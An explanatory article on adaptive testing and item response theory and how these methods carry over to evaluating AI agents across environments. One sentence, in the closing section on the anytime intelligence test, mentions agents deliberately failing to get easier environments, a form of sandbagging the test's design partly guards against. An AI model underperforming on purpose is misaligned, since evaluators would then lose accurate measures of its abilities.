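# Adaptive testing and its use on artificial agents that learn across environments

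## What does a test score assume about the test-taker?

In computerised adaptive testing, a computer picks each question based on the candidate's answers so far. Candidates who do well get harder questions, those who struggle get easier ones, and the test stops once the estimate of ability is precise enough. The method rests on item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate the chance of a correct answer to the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Large examinations such as the GRE, which American graduate schools use for admission, have relied on adaptive testing for years. Adaptive tests can be substantially shorter for the same reliability. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, cite an adaptive reading test that needed 75 questions to reach a reliability that took 125 questions picked at random.

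People who evaluate AI agents would like the same savings. An AI agent, in the current sense, is a language model with software that lets it act over many steps, such as reading files, running commands, looking at the results and trying again. One task can take dozens of steps, and each step adds to the cost. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected prices from June 2026. One pass of a leading model through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues to resolve, cost between $715 and $935, and one pass through a related set with images cost up to $2,270. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a broad comparison of agents on nine sets of tasks, at roughly $40,000 for a single run of each configuration.

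Testing agents is also slow and expensive, so evaluators want a sound estimate from few trials. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive world models from video, the slowest agent averaged 82 minutes per attempt, and nine agents took about 1,044 hours in total. The agents in *Evo-Harness* (2026) are self-evolving, meaning they change with experience. One full run took two to eight hours, and the whole set of experiments cost around $100,000.

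### Percentages depend on the questions

Giving each agent only a few tasks saves effort, but the agents' percentage scores are comparable only if they all get the same tasks or sets of equal difficulty. Wright's *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, a classic talk on educational testing, showed how badly the comparison can fail otherwise. Wright took the answers of 976 beginning law students to 48 reading questions and split the questions into the 24 easiest and the 24 hardest. The same students averaged 17.16 correct answers (72%) on the easy half and 10.38 (43%) on the hard half.

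An adaptive test gives different people different questions, steering each person towards ones they have a roughly even chance of answering correctly. A strong candidate and a weak one can both finish near 50%, so the percentage of correct answers is almost useless for telling them apart.

Published results for AI models have a similar gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) but uses only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark have no percentages that can be compared.

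Evaluators usually want something more general than a percentage score. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, separates task-oriented evaluation, which measures performance on the tasks a system was built for, from ability-oriented evaluation, which tries to establish what a system can do or learn. A percentage score describes performance on the tasks in the test. Using it to predict results on tasks the agent has not tried requires an estimate of the agent's ability and a model that connects ability to results.

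### Ability, difficulty and the logistic models

In item response theory an *item* is one scored unit of a test: a question for a person, a task or an environment for an agent. Each test-taker has an *ability*, written θ (theta), which nobody observes directly, and each item has a *difficulty*, b, on the same scale. The *item response function* is the curve that gives the chance of success on an item at each level of ability. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, only the gap between ability and difficulty matters:

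$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

The gap between ability and difficulty, θ − b, equals the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so the scale's unit is the *logit*. If a test-taker's ability is 2 logits below an item's difficulty, the odds of success are $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135 to 1, and the chance of success is 0.135/1.135, or 0.12. When ability equals difficulty, the odds are even and the chance is 0.50. When ability is 2 logits above difficulty, the odds are about 7.4 to 1 and the chance is 0.88.

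Difficulty is therefore the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of success. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so the predictions, unchanged. Analysts have to set the zero by convention, and Ho and colleagues put it at the difficulty of one particular benchmark.

Rasch's curve is equally steep for every item. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, let the steepness vary. The two-parameter logistic model gives each item a *discrimination*, a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

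$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

An item with high discrimination separates test-takers just below its difficulty from those just above it. An item with a near zero tells the evaluator almost nothing, since everyone has about the same chance on it. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for test-takers who succeed by guessing:

$$P(\text{success}) = c + (1 - c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

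With four answer options and blind guessing, the guessing floor c would be about 0.25. An item's difficulty is then the ability level at which the chance of a correct answer is halfway between c and 1, or about 0.63, instead of 0.5. An agent is very unlikely to repair a program by blind guessing, so the floor matters mostly for multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Ability 2 below difficulty | Ability equal to difficulty | Ability 2 above difficulty |
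|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Two-parameter, a = 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Three-parameter, a = 1, c = 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Birnbaum thought that items differ in discrimination, based on data from 3,805 people who took five tests of English. The correlation between success on a single item and the score on the whole test varied from item to item about five times as much as sampling error would explain. But adding a discrimination parameter changes what the ability estimate means. The Rasch model gives the same ability to two test-takers with the same number of successes on the same items, whereas the two-parameter model gives more weight to success on highly discriminating items. *Position* (2025) notes that two AI models with equal accuracy can therefore receive different abilities if their errors fall on items of different discrimination.

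Wright used the Rasch model to place all 48 questions on one scale, then estimated each law student's ability twice, once from the easy half of the test and once from the hard half. The average estimates were close, at 0.46 logits from the easy half and 0.40 from the hard half, even though the average raw scores had been 28 percentage points apart. Individual students still got two different estimates, but the differences were about as large as measurement error alone would produce.

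Analysts now fit the same model to AI agents. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks, which required finding and repairing security flaws in real software. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted Rasch model gives the top four agents a 77% chance of success, the next two 61% and the remaining five 42%. The top group's ability is about 1.5 logits above the bottom group's. Since every agent attempted every task, ranking the agents by ability gives the same order as ranking them by percentage. But the model also places tasks and agents on the same scale, which shows that 66 of the tasks have difficulties above the strongest agent's ability.

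### What the estimate takes for granted

An ability estimate of this sort rests on four assumptions.

The most obvious assumption is that ability stays fixed from the first item to the last. The formulas represent ability as θ, with no index for time. Classical test theory, the older approach that works with total scores, makes a stranger version of the same assumption. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that its "true score" is the average score a person would get by taking the same test infinitely many times without remembering the questions. According to Truong and colleagues, educational testing and AI benchmarking both developed around the assumption of fixed ability, which is now breaking down in both.

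A test score also assumes *local independence*, which means that among people of the same ability, the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. Across a group of people with different abilities, answers to different items are nearly always correlated. Suppose that half of a group has ability 2, the other half has ability −2, and everyone tries two Rasch items of difficulty 0. Over the whole group, the chance of success on the second item is 0.50. Among those who succeeded on the first, it is 0.79, because most of them come from the abler half. Within either half, success on the first item doesn't change the chance of success on the second.

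Local independence can fail for ordinary reasons. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) gives the example of a student's health or mood on the day of the test, which pushes all of that day's answers in the same direction.

The assumption does most of the mathematical work. Write $y_j = 1$ for a success on item j and $y_j = 0$ for a failure, and let $P_j(\theta)$ be the chance of success on that item. Local independence then makes the probability of a whole record of J answers a product:

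$$L(\theta) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} P_j(\theta)^{\,y_j}\,\bigl[1 - P_j(\theta)\bigr]^{\,1 - y_j}$$

Given the answers, the *likelihood* of an ability θ is the product of $P_j$ for each success and $1 - P_j$ for each failure. The ability at which it peaks is a natural estimate of θ. For example, a test-taker might succeed on Rasch items of difficulty −1 and 0 and fail one of difficulty 1. The likelihood is then 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73 = 0.27 at θ = 0, 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.50 = 0.32 at θ = 1, and 0.23 at θ = 2. It peaks near θ = 0.8.

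Because the likelihood is a product of one probability per item, a test of twenty items needs only twenty curves. Otherwise it would need a separate probability, at every level of ability, for each of the $2^{20}$ patterns of success and failure, more than a million in all. Each new answer multiplies the likelihood by one more factor, so an adaptive test can update its estimate after every item. The order of the factors doesn't matter, so the same results on the same items give the same estimate in any sequence.

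A third assumption is that a single number is enough to describe the test-taker. Analysts can relax it by giving each test-taker several abilities and replacing aθ with a weighted sum, $a_1\theta_1 + \dots + a_K\theta_K$, but they still have to decide how many abilities there are. Ho and colleagues, who describe each AI model by one number, say the assumption is false but keep it for simplicity. Their errors are systematic, in that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. In the study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon led on the 100 public tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder shared the lead on the 150 private tasks. Under the Rasch model, a harder set of tasks would lower every agent's score without changing who is ahead, so a change of leader would reflect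 either chance or differing strengths. The gaps were only a few points, so chance is a plausible explanation.

Finally, a test score assumes that the item parameters hold for everyone who takes the test. *Calibration* estimates an item's difficulty and other parameters from one group of test-takers before the item is used to test others. Wright also checked this assumption, by calibrating the reading test separately on the 325 weakest law students and the 303 strongest. The two tables for converting scores to abilities were almost indistinguishable.

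A test question can be easier for one group than for another of the same ability. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reading passage on a subject that one sex tends to know better. Truong and colleagues expect more of this problem with AI systems, which differ from one another in architecture and training more than human candidates do. Agents also differ in their scaffold, the software around the model. Ndzomga used results on a subset of tasks to predict agents' scores on the full set. The predictions were clearly worse for agents whose scaffold had not been in the data, although the predicted ranking stayed largely accurate.

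### Agents, environments and what carries over

Describing how an agent is tested on a series of tasks requires a few more terms, which apply equally to a delivery driver on a week's trial in a different unfamiliar town each day. The driver is the *agent*, who perceives, chooses and acts. The town, with its streets, traffic and parcels, is the *environment*. Each day's round is an *episode*, which is one attempt at one environment, from the start to the manager's verdict on whether the parcels arrived in time. The whole week is a *run*, which is a single pass through the sequence of episodes, including whatever the driver carries over from one day to the next.

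A *reset* returns the agent, the environment or both to the state they had before an episode. The manager can mostly reset a town by bringing the parcels back to the depot, but nobody can reset the driver, who will remember on Tuesday what worked on Monday. Any effect of an earlier episode on a later result is *carryover*. This includes what the driver has learned, but also effects that don't help, such as tiredness or damage to the van.

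Software gives the evaluator more control. In the study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, the agent is a model plus its scaffold, the environment is a code repository, and an episode is an attempt of at most an hour. Automatic checks at the end test whether the attacks no longer work and the program still does. The four attempts at each task are independent and run in separate, isolated containers, so by design nothing carries over between them. Truong and colleagues argue that even a task of many steps can count as a single test item, as long as it has a clear criterion of success at the end.

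An agent that learns across episodes may violate the assumptions of fixed ability and local independence, because its ability changes during the test and its experience with one item can change its chance of success on the next. If learning helps more on some items than on others, the item difficulties that evaluators estimated from other agents may also be wrong for it.

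## How does an adaptive test choose the next question and decide when to stop?

An adaptive test starts from a provisional estimate of ability. The computer picks the item that should narrow the estimate most, scores the answer and updates the estimate, then repeats these steps until a stopping rule ends the test. The items come from an *item bank*, a set of items that evaluators have already calibrated.

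Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, traces adaptive testing to Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test, which a psychologist gave to one child at a time. Weiss imagines a bank of 210 questions, ten for each half-year of "mental age" from 5 to 15, and an 8-year-old reputed to be bright. The examiner starts at age 9, where the child gets six of the ten questions right, then moves down until the child gets all ten right, at 7.5, and up until the child gets none right, at 10. The child answers 60 questions, and the examiner skips 50 that were probably too easy and 100 that were probably too hard.

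Binet's examiner adjusted the difficulty after every ten questions. A computer can adjust it after each question, but it needs a way to calculate how much each remaining question would help in estimating the test-taker's ability.

### How much one item can reveal

The usual measure is *Fisher information*, which is how much an item is expected to narrow the estimate at a given level of ability. For an item that ends in success or failure, it is the squared slope of the item response function divided by the variance of the result:

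$$I(\theta) = \frac{[P'(\theta)]^2}{P(\theta)\,[1 - P(\theta)]}$$

A steep curve is useful because a small difference in ability then makes a large difference to the chance of success. The variance in the denominator is the noise in a single result. In the two-parameter model the slope is $P' = aP(1-P)$, so

$$I(\theta) = \frac{a^2P^2(1-P)^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P)$$

A Rasch item has a = 1, so its information is P(1 − P). This is largest, at 0.25, when the item's difficulty equals the test-taker's ability, because the chance of success is then one half. If the item is 2 logits too easy or too hard, its information is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, so about 2.4 such items provide as much information as one well-targeted item. The official website of the ASVAB, the American military's entrance test, gives the same reason for adapting. Able applicants usually get easy items right, so those answers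 reveal little about their ability.

Discrimination changes both the height of the peak and how fast information falls away from it:

| Gap between difficulty and ability | a = 0.5 | a = 1 (Rasch) | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 0.063 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 logit | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 logits | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 3 logits | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

An item with discrimination a = 2 gives four times as much information as a Rasch item when both items' difficulty matches the test-taker's ability, but less than a quarter as much when both are 3 logits away from it.

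Guessing lowers the information further. *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models* (Chang and Ying, 2009) gives the formula for the three-parameter model. With a = 1 and a guessing floor of 0.25, the best item is slightly easy, at 0.31 logits below the test-taker's ability, and its information is only 0.155.

Under local independence, the information from separate items adds up. The standard error of the ability estimate is then approximately one over the square root of the total:

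$$SE(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}$$

Sixteen Rasch items whose difficulty matches the test-taker's ability provide 16 × 0.25 = 4 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.5 logits. If all sixteen were 2 logits too easy or too hard, they would provide about 1.7 units, and the standard error would be 0.77. Halving the standard error takes four times as much information.

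A fixed test is usually most precise for people near the average of the intended group and less precise towards the extremes (Hendrickson, 2007). Weiss simulated a fixed test of 50 highly discriminating items, all of about average difficulty. Its standard error was about 0.12 for an average test-taker but more than 0.50 for someone 1.8 standard deviations above average. Scores at that level were also about 0.5 too high on average, whereas estimates from a 50-item adaptive test had almost no bias at any level.

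### Two steps through the loop

Before the first answer, the computer has only a *prior*, a probability distribution for the test-taker's ability. A common choice is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable ability is then 0, so the computer starts with a Rasch item of difficulty 0.

Suppose the test-taker succeeds. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the chance of that success at each ability. Leaving out a constant, the logarithm of the result is $-\theta^2/2 + \ln P(\theta)$, which has the slope

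$$-\theta + 1 - P(\theta)$$

The most probable ability is where this slope is zero, at θ = 0.40. The computer therefore picks an item of difficulty 0.40 next. Suppose the test-taker fails this one. The slope becomes

$$-\theta + [1 - P_1(\theta)] - P_2(\theta)$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the chances of success on the two items. It is zero at θ = 0.07, so the next item should have a difficulty of about 0.07. The test-taker has one success and one failure, but the estimate is a little above 0 because the failure was on the harder item.

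The standard error falls slowly because the prior counts as information of 1, as much as four well-targeted Rasch items, and each answer adds a little under 0.25. It falls from 1.00 to 0.90 after one answer and to 0.82 after two. If the test-taker then succeeds on the item of difficulty 0.07, the estimate rises to 0.35 and the standard error falls to 0.76.

### Scoring with and without a prior

Maximum-likelihood scoring uses only the answers, without a prior. For Rasch items, the estimate is the ability at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. After a single success, no ability meets this condition, because the likelihood keeps rising with θ. The computer therefore needs a temporary rule until there has been at least one success and one failure. In Chang and Ying's procedure, it gives harder items until the first failure, or easier ones until the first success.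 Sorrel, Barrada and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting cognitive diagnosis computerized adaptive testing item selection rules*, instead moved the estimate halfway towards the hardest or easiest item in the bank.

Bayesian scoring avoids this problem because the prior keeps every estimate finite. The estimate can be the most probable ability, as in the example above, or the average of all possible abilities, weighted by their probability. But the prior also pulls the estimate towards the centre. If the estimate from sixteen well-targeted Rasch items alone would be 2, a standard normal prior would lower it to about 1.6. With 64 such items, the prior would lower it only to about 1.9. This pull matters most for a newcomer who is much stronger than the people the prior was based on.

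Sorrel and colleagues compared maximum likelihood and Bayesian scoring in simulated tests, using a flat prior between −4 and 4 for the Bayesian scores. After ten items, the typical error, averaged over four ways of choosing items, was 0.469 with maximum likelihood and 0.449 with Bayesian scoring. The two methods gave the same results in longer tests.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule gives everyone the same number of items. The amount of testing is then known in advance, but some estimates are more precise than others. The alternative is to stop when the standard error falls below a threshold, which makes precision about the same for everyone but lets the test length vary. Without a prior, a standard error of 0.30 requires test information of about 11.1, which means 45 well-targeted Rasch items or 12 well-targeted items with discrimination a = 2.

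Gibbons, Weiss and colleagues used a threshold of 0.30 for a psychiatric questionnaire in 2008. By Weiss's account, the computer needed an average of 27 items from a 161-item mood scale, an 83% reduction. The shorter version also separated patients with bipolar disorder from others more clearly, by 1.19 standard deviations compared with 0.63 when the researchers scored all 161 items in the conventional way. Weiss credits the greater precision of adaptive testing. But the improvement probably came largely from the statistical model used for scoring, since selecting 27 of a person's answers can't provide more information than all 161 contain.

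A precision threshold only works if the bank has enough suitable items. *CAT with a Limited Item Bank* simulated a test with a bank of only 101 items. Choosing 36 items adaptively gave noticeably more precise estimates than choosing 36 at random, but the bank had too few items to measure people at every level equally well. Most adaptive tests therefore also need a maximum length.

If the only decision is pass or fail, the computer can stop as soon as the pass mark is outside the margin of error around the candidate's estimated score. Candidates far from the pass mark therefore get shorter tests than those close to it.

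### Choosing items while the estimate is still poor

Choosing the item with maximum information *at the current estimate* makes sense only if the estimate is roughly right. After the two answers in the example, the standard error is 0.82, so the true ability is more than a logit away from the estimate about one time in five. A highly discriminating item chosen this way could then provide little information at the true ability.

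Several alternatives consider a range of plausible abilities. One uses Kullback–Leibler information, which measures how different two probability distributions are. For each item, the computer compares the chances of success and failure at the current ability estimate with those at every other ability, giving more weight to more plausible abilities. It then picks the item with the largest average difference. A "double" version compares every pair of plausible abilities instead of using the current estimate. Another rule, the global discrimination index, picks the item whose chance of success varies most across the plausible abilities.

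Sorrel and colleagues tested these rules on ten simulated banks of 500 items, with 5,000 simulated test-takers per bank. Their abilities had a standard deviation of 1. After nine items the typical errors (root mean squared) were:

| Selection rule | Maximum-likelihood scoring | Bayesian scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Fisher information | 0.568 | 0.484 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.492 | 0.493 |
| Double Kullback–Leibler | 0.463 | 0.469 |
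| Global discrimination index | 0.484 | 0.492 |

The choice of selection rule matters a lot with maximum-likelihood scoring. With Bayesian scoring, the best rule reduces the error by only about 3% compared with maximum information. The differences between rules disappeared after about 17 items with Bayesian scoring and 20 with maximum likelihood. For a short test, switching to Bayesian scoring therefore removes most of the disadvantage of using maximum information. The double Kullback–Leibler rule was about 700 times slower, but it still took only a fifth of a second per item.

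Chang and Ying instead recommend using items with low discrimination first and saving the most discriminating ones until the estimate is good enough to target them. They report that this can improve efficiency substantially. But in simulations by Sorrel and colleagues, the most accurate rule started with the most discriminating items. One likely reason is that discrimination didn't vary much in their item banks, where most values were between about 0.7 and 1.7. Ignoring guessing, an item with a discrimination of 1.7 supplies slightly more information than one with 0.7 even when both are 2 logits off target (0.090 against 0.078). Saving the most discriminating items should help more when the bank contains some with very high discrimination, or when the starting estimate could be very wrong.

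In these simulations, the computer also had every item's exact parameters. In a real bank the parameters are estimates, and a computer that selects for high discrimination will tend to pick items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance, which makes the test look more precise than it is.

### Limits on the choice of items

An adaptive test often should not use the most informative item. An algebra test that kept choosing the same kind of equation might be very precise, but it would no longer cover algebra. Chang and Ying list some typical constraints: a set share of items from each content area, correct answers spread evenly over options A to D, and few questions with negative wording.

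An adaptive test also needs to limit each item's exposure rate, which is the share of test-takers who receive it. Without limits, the computer uses a few excellent items over and over and never uses many of the others, so future candidates can learn the frequently used ones in advance. Saving highly discriminating items for later in the test also helps, because it spreads use more evenly over the bank.

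Accuracy and security can conflict. In the study by Sorrel and colleagues, the double Kullback–Leibler rule was the most accurate, but test-takers shared more items with each other under it than under maximum information. The researchers recommend it mainly for low-stakes tests.

A *shadow test* can handle many constraints at once. Before each item, the computer assembles a complete test that satisfies every constraint and includes the items already used, then gives the most informative unused item from that test. In *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, van der Linden and Veldkamp used this method to control exposure rates perfectly, with a negligible effect on the bias and error of the ability estimates. So constraints needn't reduce precision much, at least when the bank is large enough to offer good substitutes.

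### How many questions adaptive tests save people

The Rasch model gives a rough idea of how many items an adaptive test can save. Suppose a fixed test has items with difficulties scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average item then supplies information of 0.207 for someone with ability 0 and 0.116 for someone with ability 2. Sixteen perfectly targeted items would supply as much information as about 19 of these items for the first person and about 35 for the second, so the test would be 17% shorter for the first and 54% shorter for the second. An adaptive test can save more by choosing highly discriminating items, but the designer of a fixed test can choose those too.

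Early results with real test-takers were at the high end of this range. Weiss (1982), in *Improving measurement quality and efficiency with adaptive theory*, reviewed simulations and live tests that compared adaptive tests with conventional ones. In the live tests, adaptive tests needed half as many items to be equally reliable and about a third as many to be equally valid (to measure what they were meant to measure equally well). Adaptive testing also shortened sets of tests whose items came from existing conventional tests, with no loss of quality. Weiss and Kingsbury (1984) is a source for the common rule of thumb that an adaptive test can be half as long as a fixed one and still be more precise.

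Later tests have kept some of these savings despite practical constraints. The adaptive version of the ASVAB has fewer questions in each subtest than the paper version. The adaptive reading test that Truong and colleagues cite needed 40% fewer questions than random selection.

A saving of around half the questions is therefore plausible for people. The saving is larger when the adaptive test is compared with randomly chosen questions than with a well-designed fixed test, and it is larger for people far from the average. These figures also exclude calibration, which can take hundreds of test-takers before the adaptive test saves any questions.

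### Does the estimate settle on the true ability?

In an adaptive test, earlier answers determine which items come next, so standard results for fixed tests don't automatically apply. Unlucky early answers could in principle make the computer keep choosing items from the wrong part of the item bank.

Chang and Ying proved that this doesn't happen under the Rasch model if the bank has an item of every difficulty and the computer always sets the next difficulty equal to the current maximum-likelihood estimate. As the number of items n grows, the estimate converges to the true ability with probability 1 (it is *consistent*), and

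$$\sqrt{n/4}\,(\hat\theta_n - \theta) \to N(0,1)$$

This second property is *asymptotic normality*. In a long test, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard error of $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for sixteen items. No other choice of difficulties could give a smaller standard error, even if the evaluator knew the person's ability from the start.

The two-parameter model also requires every discrimination to lie between two fixed positive limits. If discriminations can grow without limit, the estimate can stay wrong however long the test runs. Chang and Ying construct a test in which the k-th item has discrimination k³. After a run of early failures the estimate is too low, and because each new item has a higher discrimination than the last, each success moves the estimate by less. The estimate has a positive probability of staying more than a logit too low forever, even if the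 test-taker succeeds on every remaining item.

Discriminations that shrink towards zero are also a problem. If the k-th item has discrimination 1/k, even an infinitely long test gives at most 0.41 total information, so the standard error never falls below about 1.56. Asymptotic normality also requires the sum of the squared discriminations to grow in a predictable way.

For the three-parameter model, Chang and Ying add a limit that keeps the guessing floor below 1. They also modify the maximum-likelihood equation, because the ordinary one can have several solutions. The estimate is again consistent and, under a similar condition on the items, asymptotically normal.

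The theorem applies to long tests with an unlimited supply of items, and Chang and Ying say that practitioners still need simulations to check a particular design. The theorem also requires that the test-taker stay the same throughout the test. Its proof assumes that the chance of success on the next item is given by that item's response function at the same θ, whatever has happened so far. If the test-taker learns, there is no single θ for the estimate to converge to.

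### Does choosing items by past answers violate local independence?

Answers in an adaptive test are related, even among people of the same ability, but this doesn't violate the assumption of local independence as long as the analysis keeps track of which item each answer belongs to.

van Rijn, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models*, use a small example. Everyone answers item A, then those who fail get an easy item B and those who succeed get a hard item C. Suppose that the difficulties are 0 for A, −1 for B and 1 for C, and that everyone has ability 0. People who fail A have a 73% chance of success on their second item, and people who succeed on A have only a 27% chance. The first answer predicts the second, which seems to be exactly what local independence rules out.

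But the first answer only predicts *which item comes second*. Anyone of ability 0 would have a 73% chance on B, whatever they did on A. Mislevy and Chang (1998), in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, a report that became a journal article in 2000, resolve the paradox by writing the selection of items into the probability. Let $j_k$ be the item in position k and $y_k$ the result. The probability of the whole record of items and answers is

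$$\prod_k \Pr(j_k \mid \text{earlier items and answers}) \;\times\; \prod_k P_{j_k}(\theta)^{\,y_k}\,[1 - P_{j_k}(\theta)]^{\,1-y_k}$$

The item-selection part of the likelihood doesn't contain the person's true ability, θ. The computer chooses each item based on the recorded answers, so its choice adds no evidence about ability beyond those answers. This part multiplies the likelihood by the same amount at every θ and can't move its peak. The rest of the likelihood is the ordinary product over the items that the person answered, so both maximum-likelihood and Bayesian scoring work as they would for a fixed test.

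Kaptur, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Dependencies in Item-Adaptive CAT Data and Differential Item Functioning Detection*, write that adaptive selection can violate local independence in a frequentist analysis that doesn't account for the identity and order of the items. They cite Mislevy and Chang in support. The claim is compatible with Mislevy and Chang's result, because scoring an adaptive test does account for which items the person received.

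Item selection does matter for other analyses. In the three-item example, everyone who answered B had failed A, so nobody can have succeeded on both. Comparing the number of people who succeeded on both with the number expected in a fixed test would show a large discrepancy, even though the model is correct. Van Rijn and colleagues show that a standard check of local independence fails in this way for tests that adapt between blocks of items. They derive a corrected check, which had a satisfactory rate of false alarms in simulations.

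To find items that are harder for one group than for another of equal ability, Kaptur and colleagues grouped test-takers by their provisional ability estimate just before each item. In simulations, this gave fewer false alarms and detected more of the unfair items than the other models they tried.

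## How was adaptive testing carried over from questions to environments?

A question on an adaptive test takes one answer, but an agent in an environment takes many actions and often has to work out the task along the way. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed an adaptive test that uses environments instead of questions. It was meant to work for people, animals and software, at any speed and any level of ability. They called it an *anytime* test because it was also meant to give a rough score if the evaluator stopped early and a better one with more time.

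They started from a definition of intelligence by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition uses the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Nobody explains the task, so the agent has to learn from the rewards what works. An agent's universal intelligence is its total reward, summed over environments with simpler ones weighted more heavily:

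$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

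Nobody could administer this definition as a test, because it covers infinitely many environments, each of which goes on forever, and no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Sampling environments at random doesn't help much, because trivial ones get most of the weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would carry about 95% of it.

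Starting with complex environments is also a problem, because an agent needs many steps to find the pattern in one, and until then even a very able agent may do no better than chance. An evaluator who already knows roughly how able the agent is can choose a suitable complexity and amount of time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to test agents the evaluator knows nothing about, so their test has to find both as it runs.

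### Which environments are suitable

Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward is a problem in a finite test, because if rewards are never negative and can't add up to more than 1, the average reward per step shrinks towards zero in long episodes, however good the agent is. Removing the limit would let a fast agent accumulate reward by acting at random. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore let each reward range from −1 to 1 and score an episode by its average reward. A negative reward needn't be a punishment. For example, an ape could get nothing for a reward below −1/3, one piece of fruit for a reward between −1/3 and 1/3, and two pieces for anything higher.

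Environments must also be *balanced*, which means that random behaviour earns zero on average in the long run. In one of their examples, a robot faces three cells and has a button for each. One cell holds a white ball, one a black ball, and one is empty. Pressing the button for the cell with the white ball earns 1, the black ball −1 and the empty cell 0. The balls move at random among four of the six possible arrangements. A robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5, because the first cell never holds the black ball. Always pressing the second or third averages −0.25, and pressing at random averages zero. A robot that looks at the cells and presses the button for the white ball would average 1.

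The third requirement is that the agent's actions keep affecting its rewards. An environment is *reward-sensitive* if, at every point, the agent has at least two sequences of actions that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. The agent can still make an irreversible mistake, such as going through the wrong door, as long as its actions affect the rewards on the other side. Ordinary draughts fails this requirement because some positions are lost whatever the player does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest changing the scoring so that losing in 45 moves is better than losing in 25.

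Finally, the test needs a computable measure of complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use the length of the program that generates the environment plus the logarithm of its longest response time. This measure is an imperfect guide to difficulty, since some environments with long programs are easy.

### The algorithm

The anytime test keeps track of a complexity level, ξ (xi), and a time limit for each environment, τ (tau). It works as follows:

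1. Start with ξ = 1, a time limit of one microsecond and a total reward of zero.
2. Choose a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that the agent has not yet tried, with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent act in the environment until the time limit, and calculate its average reward, r.
4. Add r to the total.
5. Change the complexity level from ξ to ξ + ξ·r/2.
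6. Lengthen the time limit by half, from τ to τ + τ/2.
7. Mark the environment as used. If there is testing time left, return to step 2.
8. Divide the total by the number of environments used, and report this mean reward as the agent's score.

A reward of 1 raises the complexity level by half, a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged and a reward of −1 halves it. An agent that earns 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4 in its first three environments would produce this record:

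| Environment | Complexity level | Average reward | New complexity level | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −0.4 | 1.40 | 0.30 |

Making the change proportional to the reward is partly a defence against agents that fail on purpose to get easier environments.

The complexity level can also rise without any success. An agent that acts at random earns about zero, which should keep the level roughly constant, but step 2 raises the level by 1 once the agent has used up the limited number of simple environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect a fast random agent to reach very high complexity in a long test while its score stays at zero. The level an agent reaches therefore doesn't show on its own that the agent did well.

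The time limit grows by half in every round, whatever the agent's results, so 40 rounds take it from one microsecond to $1.5^{40}$ microseconds, or about 11 seconds. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe start so low because software may react in microseconds while people take seconds. An agent that needs a second for each action can do nothing in the first 35 rounds, when the limit is below one second, but those rounds take less than three seconds altogether.

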